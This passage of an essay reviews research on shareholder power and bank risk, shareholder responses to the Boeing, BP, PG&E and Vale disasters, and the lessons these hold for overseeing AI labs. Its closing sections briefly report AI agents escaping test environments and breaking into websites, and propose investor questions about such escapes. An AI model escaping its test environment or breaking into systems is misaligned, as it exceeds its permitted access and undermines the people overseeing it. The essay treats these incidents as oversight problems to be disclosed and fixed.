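| What lenders get | 95 | 95 | 70 | 82.5 |
| What shareholders keep | 5 | 25 | 0 | 12.5 |

The bet loses 5 on average, yet the value of the shares rises from 5 to 12.5. Shareholders keep everything above 95 if the bet succeeds, but limited liability means they lose only their 5 if it fails. The lenders bear the rest of the loss.

Shareholders gain from this bet only if the bank owes more than 80. If it owed only 60, the bet would cut the value of their shares from 40 to 35, and they would reject it.

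Lenders who expected the bet would charge more interest or forbid it in the loan contract. But depositors have little reason to watch for it when the government insures their deposits, and other lenders are less careful when they expect the government to rescue the bank.

Managers may be more cautious than shareholders, because a chief executive whose bank fails loses their job and reputation. In theory, banks would therefore take more risk when their shareholders have more power over managers. After the 2008 crisis, many people instead assumed that weak shareholders had let executives gamble for bonuses, and Congress gave shareholders an advisory vote on executive pay.

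### Banks with a dominant owner

Laeven and Levine (2008), in *Bank Governance, Regulation, and Risk Taking*, published in a journal the following year, tested the prediction on 288 large listed banks in 48 countries. They measured shareholder power by the largest owner's share of the bank's profits in 2001, and counted it as zero if nobody held 10% of the votes. Their main measure of risk was the distance from insolvency:

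z = (ROA + E/A) / σ(ROA)

ROA is the bank's yearly profit as a share of its assets, E/A is its shareholders' capital as a share of its assets, and σ(ROA) is the standard deviation of ROA. Suppose a bank has an ROA of 1%, capital of 9%, and a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Its z is (1 + 9) / 0.5 = 20, so its profit would have to fall 20 standard deviations below normal to use up its capital.

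Banks with powerful owners were closer to insolvency. Laeven and Levine measured this with a z-score, which is lower for banks closer to insolvency. By their main estimate, a hypothetical bank with a z-score of 20 would instead score about 13 if its largest owner's share were 28 percentage points higher. When they compared banks only with others in the same country, the effect was about half as large and only marginally significant.

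The same regulation also had different effects under different owners. Stricter capital rules were associated with lower risk at banks without a large owner, but with higher risk at banks where one owner was entitled to half the profits. Deposit insurance was associated with higher risk only at banks with a large owner. Laeven and Levine argue that a powerful owner can exploit the insurance and offset the cost of stricter capital rules by taking more risk elsewhere.

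In countries with the strongest legal protection for small shareholders, the size of the largest stake made no significant difference to how much risk a bank took. Small shareholders there may already have been able to get the risk they wanted. Laeven and Levine mostly measured risk between 1996 and 2001, so their study shows which banks were fragile in ordinary times but not which ones caused the later crisis. None of the ten largest American banks in the study had a large owner.

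### Boards and institutional investors in the crisis

Beltratti and Stulz studied the share returns of large banks around the world from July 2007 to December 2008 (summarised in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, 2012). They measured shareholder power with a commercial index of how well a bank's board served shareholders. *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), the full paper, found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did significantly worse in the crisis and cut their lending more. These banks had been no less risky before the crisis.

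This is strong evidence against the claim that bad governance, in the usual sense, caused the banks' losses. It is weaker evidence that shareholders pushed banks to gamble, because finding that banks with stronger shareholders were no less risky doesn't show that they were riskier. Beltratti and Stulz also point out that they were explaining why some banks did worse than others, not why the crisis happened.

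In *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012) studied 296 large banks, brokers and insurers in 30 countries. They looked at how much of each firm belonged to institutions such as mutual funds and pension plans at the end of 2006, and how many of its directors were independent of management. They measured risk before the crisis by the volatility of each firm's share price and a credit-rating company's estimate of its chance of default.

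Firms with more institutional ownership took more risk before the crisis and lost more of their share value between January 2007 and September 2008. Having a single large shareholder made no clear difference to those losses, although it did make a difference to risk in Laeven and Levine's study.

Firms with more independent boards also had worse returns, but they had not taken more risk. Their directors raised more new capital during the crisis, which hurt existing shareholders and protected lenders. To see why, suppose the invented bank has made its bet, doesn't yet know the result, and raises 25 in cash from new investors. It will then have assets of 145 or 95, so its lenders will be paid in full either way. The shares will be worth 25 on average, and the new investors will want all of that in return for their 25. The old shareholders, whose shares were worth 12.5, will be left with nothing.

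A poor return in the crisis can therefore be a sign of prudence. Erkens and colleagues found that firms that raised more capital were less likely than similar firms to disappear from the stock market during the crisis.

### Chief executives with a lot to lose

Shareholders can also influence a bank by paying its chief executive in shares. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) examined 95 American banks. They used each chief executive's holdings at the end of 2006 to calculate how much money the executive would gain if the bank's shares rose by 1%, then compared this with the bank's results from July 2007 to December 2008.

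Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse. An increase of one standard deviation in the executive's potential gain was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower. However, they found no reliable link when they measured the executive's holdings as a percentage of the bank. After allowing for other differences, they also found no link between worse returns and larger cash bonuses or stock options, which the public blamed most.

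The executives don't seem to have known that they were making a bad bet. At the end of 2006, James Cayne of Bear Stearns held about $1.06 billion in his firm's shares and options, and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers held $912 million. The chief executives Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied did not sell in anticipation of the crisis, and they lost enormous sums. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the executives took risks that they expected shareholders to welcome, and that turned out badly.

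The executives had already taken a lot of money out, though. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns received a total of about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman about $1 billion. Executives who had taken out that much could lose the rest and still be rich. Their losses are therefore weaker evidence that they had every reason to be careful, though this doesn't prove that they gambled knowingly.

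### Banks whose shareholders could not replace the board

In *Management insulation and bank failures*, Ferreira, Kershaw and colleagues (2021) asked how long a majority of shareholders would need to take control of a bank's board. They read the charters and bylaws of 276 American banks and the state laws that applied to them. Shareholders could replace the board almost immediately at some banks, but at others they would have to win votes at two annual meetings in a row. Ferreira and colleagues classed the managers of the latter banks as insulated.

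In 2008 and 2009, 56% of the banks received money from the government's main rescue programme. Banks whose managers were insulated in 2003 were at least 18 percentage points less likely to receive it. An earlier version of the paper, *Shareholder Empowerment and Bank Bailouts*, put the difference at 19 to 26 points.

A rescue is an imperfect sign of weakness, because the government may have given the largest banks little choice about accepting one, and some banks were too weak to qualify. The result held when the researchers left out the largest banks and those that repaid the money early, and it grew stronger when they counted banks too weak to be rescued. Among banks approved for the money, those with insulated managers were also about 28 percentage points more likely to turn it down.

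But insulation from shareholders did not predict a bank's profits or share returns, which is puzzling if insulated banks were healthier. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the rescue money propped up the weaker banks' results. They also stress that they found a correlation and did not show that shareholder pressure caused the rescues.

### Did shareholders cause the risk?

Only some of these studies measured how much risk the banks took before the crisis. The others measured losses, which also depend on luck and on what each bank did once the crisis began.

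| Study | Where shareholders had more influence, was risk higher beforehand? | What happened in the crisis? |
|---|---|---|
| Laeven and Levine | Yes, at banks with a large owner | Not covered |
| Beltratti and Stulz | No lower | Worse returns |
| Erkens and colleagues | Yes for institutional ownership, no for independent boards | Worse returns for both |
| Fahlenbrach and Stulz | Not measured | Worse returns |
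| Ferreira and colleagues | Not measured directly | More rescues |

Where banks with powerful shareholders took more risk, the shareholders may have chosen risky banks rather than made them risky. Ing-Haw Cheng, Harrison Hong and José Scheinkman argued in *Yesterday's Heroes* (2015) that some financial firms are in riskier businesses and have to pay their managers more, because managers dislike holding risky shares. The economists measured this existing risk by the volatility of a firm's shares many years earlier. Riskier firms did pay more, and institutional investors were more likely to own them. A fund that wanted high returns could have bought Lehman's shares because Lehman was already aggressive, without asking it to borrow more.

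This objection most weakens the finding about institutional ownership, since funds can buy and sell shares at any time. It is less damaging to the findings on dominant owners and insulated managers, because bank ownership and charters change slowly. Laeven and Levine also got similar results when they predicted an owner's stake from the stakes at other banks in the same country. But cautious banks may be more likely to write charters that keep impatient shareholders out.

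A later study supports the view that government guarantees made shareholders want more risk. In *Corporate Governance and Bank Insolvency Risk*, Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and colleagues (2014) found that shareholder-friendly governance was associated with a higher risk of insolvency in an international sample from 2004 to 2008. The link was stronger at large banks and in countries with sound public finances, where a rescue was most believable. A preference among funds for risky businesses would not obviously explain why public finances mattered.

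### Banks with strong risk officers

Some banks took less risk than others even though their shareholders were similar. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large American banks on the strength of their risk management. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was among its best-paid executives. Banks with high scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, banks with high scores also had a lower risk of extreme losses the following year.

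Whom the risk officer reports to also seems to matter. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that banks did better in the crisis if the risk officer reported directly to the board instead of to the chief executive. Becht, Bolton and Röell (2011) reviewed the evidence in *Why Bank Governance is Different* and similarly concluded that banks with stronger risk officers lost less on average.

A careful chief executive may be more willing to appoint a powerful risk officer, so the officers may not deserve all the credit. Still, the experience of these banks suggests that AI investors could, without giving up returns, ask for a senior safety officer who reports to the directors and whom the chief executive can't easily overrule. This would help only with dangers that also threaten the company. A bank's risk officer protects the bank's own money, and nobody has tested whether such an officer also protects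 outsiders.

### Did diversified shareholders want the gamble?

Laeven and Levine treat diversification as a reason to take more risk, because an owner with only a little money in a bank loses little if it fails. John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon reached the opposite conclusion in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014). When a very large bank fails, other companies lose credit and customers, so a universal owner, who holds shares across the whole market, loses money on those companies too. Managers paid in their own bank's shares don't bear those additional losses.

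Suppose a fund owns 1% of the invented bank and 1% of every other company, and the bank's failure would cost the other companies 40 in total. The bet raises the bank's share value by 7.5, so the fund gains 0.075. But the bank then has a 50% chance of failing, which costs the fund an average of 0.2 on its other shares, so the fund should oppose the bet. A chief executive who owns 1% of the bank and nothing else gains the same 0.075 and should support it.

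Which side is right depends on how far the damage from a failure spreads. Diversified owners are more tolerant of a small bank's collapse than other owners, but less tolerant of one that would bring down the economy. Armour and Gordon therefore thought the share price was a bad guide for managers of very large banks, and wanted the law to hold those banks' directors and officers to a stricter standard.

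In the crisis, diversified investors suffered the kind of losses that Armour and Gordon describe. American shares fell by more than half between October 2007 and March 2009. Institutional shareholders had a financial reason to want restraint and, at many banks, enough votes to press for it. Yet Becht and colleagues found no evidence that they had opposed aggressive risk-taking.

Shareholders may not have seen the danger. If chief executives with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake misjudged their own banks, a fund with shares in thousands of companies was unlikely to do better. Competition also discouraged restraint. In July 2007 Citigroup's chief executive, Chuck Prince, told the *Financial Times* that while the music was playing, "you've got to get up and dance". But banks could resist this pressure. By January 2008 Citigroup had reported $18 billion of losses on risky mortgages, according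 to company figures cited by Erkens and colleagues, while JPMorgan Chase had reported $1.3 billion.

### How far AI labs resemble banks

#### Leverage

Frontier labs owe much less relative to their value than the firms that Erkens and colleagues studied did. Those firms' debts and other liabilities averaged 90% of assets, so a 10% fall in assets would have wiped out the average firm's shareholders. Anthropic has promised about $895 billion in purchases and leases, while its shares were worth about $1.75 trillion after their first day of trading. Counting those promises as debt overstates what Anthropic owes, because it gets computing power in return. Even when counted that way, they make up only about a third of the combined value of the promises and shares.

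Anthropic's shareholders therefore have far more of their own money to lose than a bank's, and should reject many bets that a bank's shareholders would accept. This could change quickly, because most of that $1.75 trillion depends on expected growth. If the shares fell to $300 billion and the promises stayed the same, the promises would make up three quarters of the total. A lab in that position would be more tempted to risk everything on its next model.

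#### Deposit insurance

No government scheme guarantees loans to AI labs, so lenders and suppliers have a reason to check whether a lab can pay them. They have much less reason to check whether its models are safe for strangers, because they can ignore an accident that hurts only other people if they still expect to be paid.

#### Expected bailouts

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government might guarantee loans for AI chips. She soon withdrew the suggestion, and Sam Altman said OpenAI didn't want such guarantees. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for AI.

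Investors may expect a government to rescue a leading lab, since it could decide that the lab was too important to the economy or to national security to fail. But a government would be more likely to rescue a lab after a market crash than after the lab's model had killed people, when it might shut the lab down instead. So the hope of a rescue is a stronger reason to overspend on chips than to skip safety tests.

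#### Harm to third parties

Bank shareholders gain from a bad bet at the expense of lenders. Shareholders in an AI lab with little debt can instead gain at the expense of the public, because the lab can't pay for harm that exceeds its value.

People harmed by a model are in a worse position than a bank's lenders, who chose to lend and charged interest for the risk. They may never have dealt with the lab. In a large enough disaster, the public would be like a deposit insurer that charges no premium and can't inspect the bank.

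#### Control by founders

The bank studies lead to conflicting predictions about labs that their founders control. Ordinary shareholders can't take over the board of Alphabet or Meta as long as the founders keep their votes, so by Ferreira and colleagues' measure, the managers of both companies are more insulated than those of almost any bank. That should make the companies safer. But Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg are also powerful owners, and Laeven and Levine found that banks with a powerful owner took more risk.

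In theory, founders might be more careful than other large owners because so much of their wealth is in one company. Laeven and Levine looked for signs of this at banks. Their results didn't change when they controlled for whether a founder or a founder's descendant sat on the board, and banks with very large owners followed the same pattern as other banks.

In 2026, shareholders asked Meta to give every share one vote. The change would have weakened Meta's dominant owner, which might have made the company more careful, but it would also have exposed managers to more pressure from other shareholders, which might have made it less careful. The bank studies don't show which effect would be larger.

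## Did shareholders prevent disasters at Boeing, BP and other safety-critical firms?

Companies that build aircraft, drill for oil or run power lines can kill people and cost their shareholders billions when they neglect safety. Boeing, BP and the Californian power company PG&E all had well-publicised safety problems years before their worst accidents, but their shareholders did very little about them in time. Mining investors did better, but they too started to act only after a disaster.

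### Boeing

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157. In both cases a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

#### What people knew before the crashes

Pension funds later sued Boeing's directors. The fullest account of the warnings is in the judge's ruling, *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021). The judge took the facts from the funds' complaint and its attached documents. The directors denied wrongdoing.

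Boeing was losing sales to a more efficient Airbus jet, so in 2011 it decided to put larger engines on the old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines tended to tip the nose up, and Boeing added software called MCAS to correct this. MCAS relied on a single sensor, of a type that failed in more than 216 incidents reported to the FAA, the American aviation regulator, between 2004 and 2019. Engineers proposed a cross-check in 2013, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS failure within four seconds, although its own analysis had found that the failure could be catastrophic if they took more than ten.

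Investors couldn't see any of this, but they could see other signs of trouble. The FAA grounded Boeing's 787 in 2013 after battery fires, and in 2015 Boeing agreed to pay the regulator $12 million, little more than an hour's revenue, over quality and safety violations.

Boeing's directors knew little more than its investors. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the company's internal safety review board had no way of reporting to the directors. In summer 2018 a manager at the 737 factory warned a superior that "all my internal warning bells are going off", but the warning never reached the board.

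Shareholder proposals at Boeing in those years covered subjects such as lobbying and whether one person should be both chairman and chief executive. No large shareholder is known to have asked how the directors oversaw aircraft safety. Between 2013 and early 2019, Boeing spent about $43 billion buying back its own shares, which gave each remaining share a larger part of the company.

Competition with Airbus explains the aircraft's design better than the buybacks that critics often blame for the crashes. Boeing had $43 billion to spare, so it could easily have afforded a second sensor. Its managers' stronger motive was probably to keep the aircraft so similar to the old 737 that airlines wouldn't have to train pilots in a simulator. The buybacks do show what Boeing thought its shareholders wanted.

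#### Between the two crashes

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the existing fleet would have a fatal MCAS accident every two to three years if Boeing didn't correct the software. Boeing's directors first discussed the crash on an optional phone call more than three weeks after it happened. At their December meeting, they spent five minutes on a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. On the second day of that meeting, Boeing announced a 20% dividend increase and a new $20 billion buyback programme.

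In February 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the directors that the shares had recently closed at a record high. Later that month, two weeks before the second aircraft crashed, the directors decided to put off any investigation of their own.

During those four months, the share price gave Boeing's directors no sign that anything was badly wrong. Investors had seen a nearly new aircraft crash and had read in the *Wall Street Journal* that Boeing hadn't told pilots about MCAS, yet they pushed the shares to a record high.

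#### Who paid

The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021). That included most of a $2.5 billion criminal settlement, $500 million of which went to victims' families.

In September 2021 Zurn let the pension funds' oversight suit against Boeing's directors proceed, and two months later the directors agreed to settle it for $237.5 million. The funds' lawyers, Lieff Cabraser, called it the largest cash settlement of such a claim in a Delaware court. But the directors' insurers paid all of it, and the money went to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. The settlement covered about 1.2% of the $20 billion loss. New York State's pension fund, one of the lead plaintiffs, owned about 0.2% of Boeing, so its share of the loss was about $42 million and its share of the settlement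 was about $500,000 before legal fees.

Boeing also agreed to have at least three directors with experience of aerospace or safety, to keep an independent chairman, and to appoint an ombudsman for employees who feared retaliation. These reforms were sensible, but they came after 346 people had died. *Boeing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) points out that Delaware courts have allowed suits of this kind after a "corporate trauma". Shareholders will struggle to show that directors ignored a danger to the company until that danger has done some harm.

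#### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place.

This was a manufacturing mistake, not a design flaw, and no director could have been expected to notice missing bolts. It was still a fair test of the reforms, because the settlement was supposed to help employees report problems. In February 2024, an expert panel the FAA had appointed in 2023 reported that some Boeing employees still feared retaliation for raising safety concerns.

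Regulators and customers then put more visible pressure on Boeing than its shareholders did. The FAA stopped the company from increasing 737 MAX production. The heads of several American airlines asked to meet Boeing's directors without the chief executive, David Calhoun, who soon announced he would leave by the end of the year. In May, shareholders re-elected Calhoun, a director since 2009, to the board and approved his pay.

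Investors had more leverage that October, when Boeing needed cash. But they wanted so many of its new shares that Boeing enlarged the sale and raised more than $20 billion.

### BP

BP's investors had five years of warnings before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that BP had ordered deep budget cuts at the refinery even though much of the equipment was in poor repair.

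A separate panel, led by the former secretary of state James Baker, reported in January 2007 that BP had paid much more attention to personal safety, such as preventing falls and vehicle accidents, than to process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks. BP's managers had wrongly taken its improving injury rate as a sign that the refineries were safe. In October 2009 the American workplace safety regulator proposed a record $87 million fine because BP had failed to fix hazards at Texas City.

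Despite all this, BP was still in the Dow Jones Sustainability World Index, which is supposed to contain the most responsible large companies. The index's compilers removed it only after the Deepwater Horizon spill. Raters can easily collect injury rates and written policies, but these are of very little use for predicting whether a well is about to explode.

In April 2010 the shareholders trying hardest to influence BP were worried about the risks of extracting oil from Canadian tar sands, not about offshore drilling. BP's shareholders voted on a proposal about the tar sands risks on 15 April, and about 6% supported it. Five days later the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in history.

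BP's clean-up and legal costs from the spill came to $65 billion, according to Tomei and colleagues, and its shares lost 55% of their value. BP also suspended its dividend, which hurt the many British pension funds that relied on it. At the next annual meeting, about a quarter of the votes went against the director who chaired the board's safety committee, but he kept his seat.

Tomei and colleagues credit investors' enquiries after the spill with substantial improvements in BP's governance and safety. BP did replace its chief executive and create a central safety division with the power to intervene in its operations. But it was also facing criminal charges and enormous civil claims, and the US government later temporarily barred it from new contracts. BP would probably have made these changes even without investors' enquiries.

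Their other evidence is that BP allocated $5 billion a year to moving from risky oil and gas operations into renewable energy. This doesn't show that BP's remaining wells became safer, and the policy didn't last. In February 2025 BP cut its planned low-carbon spending to no more than $2 billion a year and promised to produce more oil and gas, while the activist investor Elliott was pressing it for better returns.

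### PG&E

PG&E is a good test of whether liability makes shareholders careful, because California law makes a power company pay for property its equipment burns even if the company wasn't negligent. Its investors also had plenty of warning. One of its gas pipelines exploded in 2010, killing eight people, and in 2016 a jury convicted the company of breaking pipeline safety rules and obstructing the investigation. Its power lines then started many of the fires that swept northern California in October 2017.

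On 8 November 2018, a worn metal hook broke on a nearly 100-year-old PG&E transmission line. The live wire started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, when it expected to owe more than $30 billion for fires. Its shares had fallen from about $70 in autumn 2017 to less than $10. The old shareholders still kept their shares when PG&E left bankruptcy in 2020, but the company had issued so many new ones that each represented a much smaller part of the business. Some investment funds had bought in cheaply after the fires and had a chance to profit.

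PG&E promised $13.5 billion to a trust for victims of its fires, but it paid about half of that in its own shares, so the victims' compensation depended on its share price. The trust eventually paid only about 70% of each approved claim. Customers also paid, because California set up a $21 billion fund for future wildfires and raised half of it through a charge on electricity bills.

Liability for a fire could certainly cost PG&E's shareholders money, but they had no practical way to find one worn hook among thousands of miles of lines. They could have asked how many parts as old as that hook PG&E had never inspected closely, though there is little public sign that they asked anything so specific before the fire.

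During PG&E's bankruptcy, investment funds helped choose a new board. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, objected that too many of the proposed directors were financiers with little safety experience. The federal judge supervising PG&E's probation for the pipeline crimes put stronger pressure on the company to be cautious, barring it from paying dividends until it met its obligations to clear trees near its lines.

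### The mine waste dams

Mines produce huge quantities of tailings, the crushed rock and water left after a company extracts the metal. Companies often store tailings behind dams. In the cheapest common design, called upstream construction, they raise the dam by building each new section partly on the waste already behind it.

On 25 January 2019 an upstream dam belonging to the mining company Vale collapsed near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho, killing 272 people, counting two unborn children. Investors had a warning here too, because in 2015 a dam belonging to a company that Vale half-owned had collapsed in the same state and killed 19 people. An outside certifier had declared the Brumadinho dam stable months before it failed. Vale lost about a quarter of its market value on the next trading day.

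Adam Matthews, a Church of England pension official, admitted that investors had paid "insufficient attention" to tailings and had in effect treated them as an externality (Church of England, 2019). Matthews and John Howchin, who advised Sweden's public pension funds on ethics, then organised a response.

#### Asking every company the same questions

On 5 April 2019, the investors wrote to hundreds of listed companies, asking each to publish a list of all its tailings dams and answer 20 questions about every one. The questions included where the dam was, how the company had built it, how much waste it held, and whether an engineer had ever doubted its stability.

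| Date of count | Companies contacted | Companies that replied | Replies as a share of the mining industry's market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 655 | 202 (31%) | 50% |
| October 2019 | 726 | 310 (43%) | 69% |
| May 2021 | 721 | 341 (47%) | 86% |

The 47% figure makes the response look worse than it was. According to the Church of England, 197 of the companies that never replied turned out to have no relevant dams, and another 188 companies replied that they had none. That leaves 336 companies that had dams or might have had them. About a third of these (114), including most of the largest, published the full details investors wanted. Another 39 asked for more time or hadn't yet published anything, and 183 never replied. Claims Journal (2019) reported that most Chinese and Indian miners provided nothing in the first months.

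*Tailings facility disclosures reveal stability risks* (Franks, Stringer and colleagues, 2021) combined the answers into a database of 1,743 dams. Three of the researchers worked for the investors' initiative. Companies reported that 10% of the dams had at some point had a notable stability problem or failed to get a certificate of stability. For upstream dams still in use, the figure was 18.3%. Engineers had argued for years about whether upstream dams were more dangerous in practice, without good enough data to settle it. For 501 of the dams, the company had never formally considered what would happen downstream if the dam collapsed.

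#### The standard and who follows it

The investors also wanted rules for managing the dams. The UN Environment Programme, the UN-backed investor network Principles for Responsible Investment, and the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), which represents many of the largest miners, published a global standard in August 2020. ICMM's members promised that their most dangerous dams would meet it by August 2023 and the rest by August 2025, according to *International Council on Mining and Metals releases tailings progress report*.

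The companies missed the deadline for many of their 836 dams. By August 2025, 67% fully met the standard and the other 33% met part of it, CIM Magazine reported. The companies had at least begun with the dams that could kill the most people, and over 80% of those complied, compared with between 53% and 65% in the less dangerous categories.

By January 2024, 77 listed companies with just over half of the industry's market value had committed to the standard, but 126 mostly smaller ones had not (Church of England, 2024). The Church's pension board had already decided to vote against the chairs of companies that refused, as *Investor Action to Target Companies Not Implementing Global Industry Standard on Tailings* explains.

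The compliance figures come from the companies' own disclosures. An independent institute to audit and certify the dams opened in Johannesburg in January 2025, six years after the disaster (Insurance Journal, 2025). In November 2026, it was still working out how to conduct the audits when it abruptly cancelled a public workshop. Fourteen campaign groups then asked it to explain the cancellation and prove that it was independent of the mining industry (Earthworks, *Civil Society Calls for Transparency and Independence*, 2026).

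#### Are the dams safer?

Nobody can yet show that the investors prevented a collapse. Suppose each of the ICMM members' 836 dams had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure each year, and the standard halved it. We would expect about four failures in five years without the standard and two with it, but either number could easily occur by chance in both cases. Brazil also banned upstream dams in 2019, so investors can't take all the credit for any improvement there.

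The worst remaining dangers may be at companies that investors can't reach. Franks and colleagues estimated that the world had at least 8,100 tailings dams, not counting abandoned ones. The roughly 560 ICMM dams that fully comply are about 7% of that total. Franks and colleagues' database had no dams belonging to private or state-owned companies.

In September 2022 a dam collapsed at Jagersfontein, an old South African diamond mine owned by an unlisted company. The Church of England put the death toll at two, while a South African campaigner put it at five in Earthworks' *Another Tailings Disaster in South Africa* (2026). In August 2026 another South African dam burst and injured one person. According to *Slimes dam collapse raises safety and transparency issues anew* (Stoddard, 2026), that dam was unregistered and had been "showing signs of the trouble to come".

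### Why mining investors achieved more

The mining investors could count the hazards because a tailings dam is a large structure in a known place, and its owner usually knows how it was built. Once companies had published the coordinates, outsiders could also check the dams with satellite images. To find the hazard at Boeing, shareholders would have had to ask how many flight control systems depended on one sensor, and nobody outside the company had much reason to think of that question.

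The timing also helped, because the investors sent their letter ten weeks after Brumadinho, when mining executives had seen what a collapse could do to a company. The request was also easy to meet. Most large companies already had the information and could publish it without mining less or falling behind a rival.

More than 100 investors supported the initiative, but two small organisations did most of the organising. The Church of England's pension board managed only £3.2 billion of the supporters' combined $25 trillion. Two people who cared about the subject could agree on 20 questions much faster than 100 funds could, and the other funds only had to add their names.

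Once the standard was published, investors could simply ask companies whether they would comply, and by when. A fund manager who knew nothing about engineering could read a list of the companies that had refused and vote against their chairs. The raters who assessed BP, by contrast, had plenty of information but looked at the wrong things.

### Does AI have the same advantages?

AI investors could begin with a similar letter, and they would need to send it to only about five companies. They might ask each lab to list its most capable models, including any used only internally. For each model, the lab would say who tested it, how long the tests took and whether the model had ever got out of its test environment. The labs wouldn't have to agree on every definition first, since the mining companies' answers were useful even though they rated the danger of their dams under 62 different systems.

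But outsiders would find it much harder to check the answers. Satellites can monitor a dam but not a model's escape attempts, and Anthropic's first search of its own records missed a break-in. A lab also changes its models every few months, while a dam may stand for a century. The investors could easily repeat BP's mistake of measuring whatever is simplest to count. They might track how often a model uses offensive language and take a low number as evidence that it won't help someone build a weapon.

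AI has not had a disaster comparable to the 2019 Brumadinho dam collapse. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 are not known to have killed anyone, and the company's valuation kept rising. AI lab executives have therefore had less of a scare than mining executives did after Brumadinho.

A small group of pension funds could organise an AI initiative as easily as the mining one. They would have less power over a lab that refused to answer, since voting against the chair achieves little at a company whose founders control the votes. However, the largest miners mostly answered without a vote, partly because their competitors were answering too. If one lab published a full list, that could put similar pressure on the rest.

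AI has several partial standards but no equivalent of the global standard for mining dams. California and the European Union tell labs what to report, though much of that information goes only to officials. Even a good standard might come too late. The mining industry had one 19 months after the Brumadinho dam collapse, but five years after that, a third of leading companies' dams still didn't fully comply.

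### When the first disaster is too large

Learning from disasters works well when each one does limited harm. Suppose an industry would have ten accidents over the coming decades, each killing 300 people. If it fixes the problem completely after the first, it prevents the other nine and saves 2,700 of the 3,000 lives.

Now suppose that one of the ten accidents would kill a million people, and that each is equally likely to happen first. There is a 90% chance that a smaller accident comes first and teaches the industry how to prevent the large one, but a 10% chance that the large one comes first. The expected number of deaths is now about 100,000, even though the industry learns just as quickly as before.

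Both calculations assume that companies learn the right lesson from the first accident. Boeing's directors had more than four months to learn from the crash in Indonesia, and BP had five years to learn from Texas City. BP's second disaster also happened in a different part of the business, so fixing every fault at its refineries would not have prevented it. Similarly, stopping a lab's agents from breaking into websites might do nothing to stop a different model from helping someone make a biological weapon.

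The mining investors asked about past stability problems as well as collapses, and companies reported such problems at about 170 dams, most of which were still standing. Boeing's shareholders didn't ask about warning signs even after 189 people had died. Investors in AI labs could follow the mining investors' example and treat an AI agent's escape from a test environment as a problem the lab has to explain and fix, without waiting for people to die.
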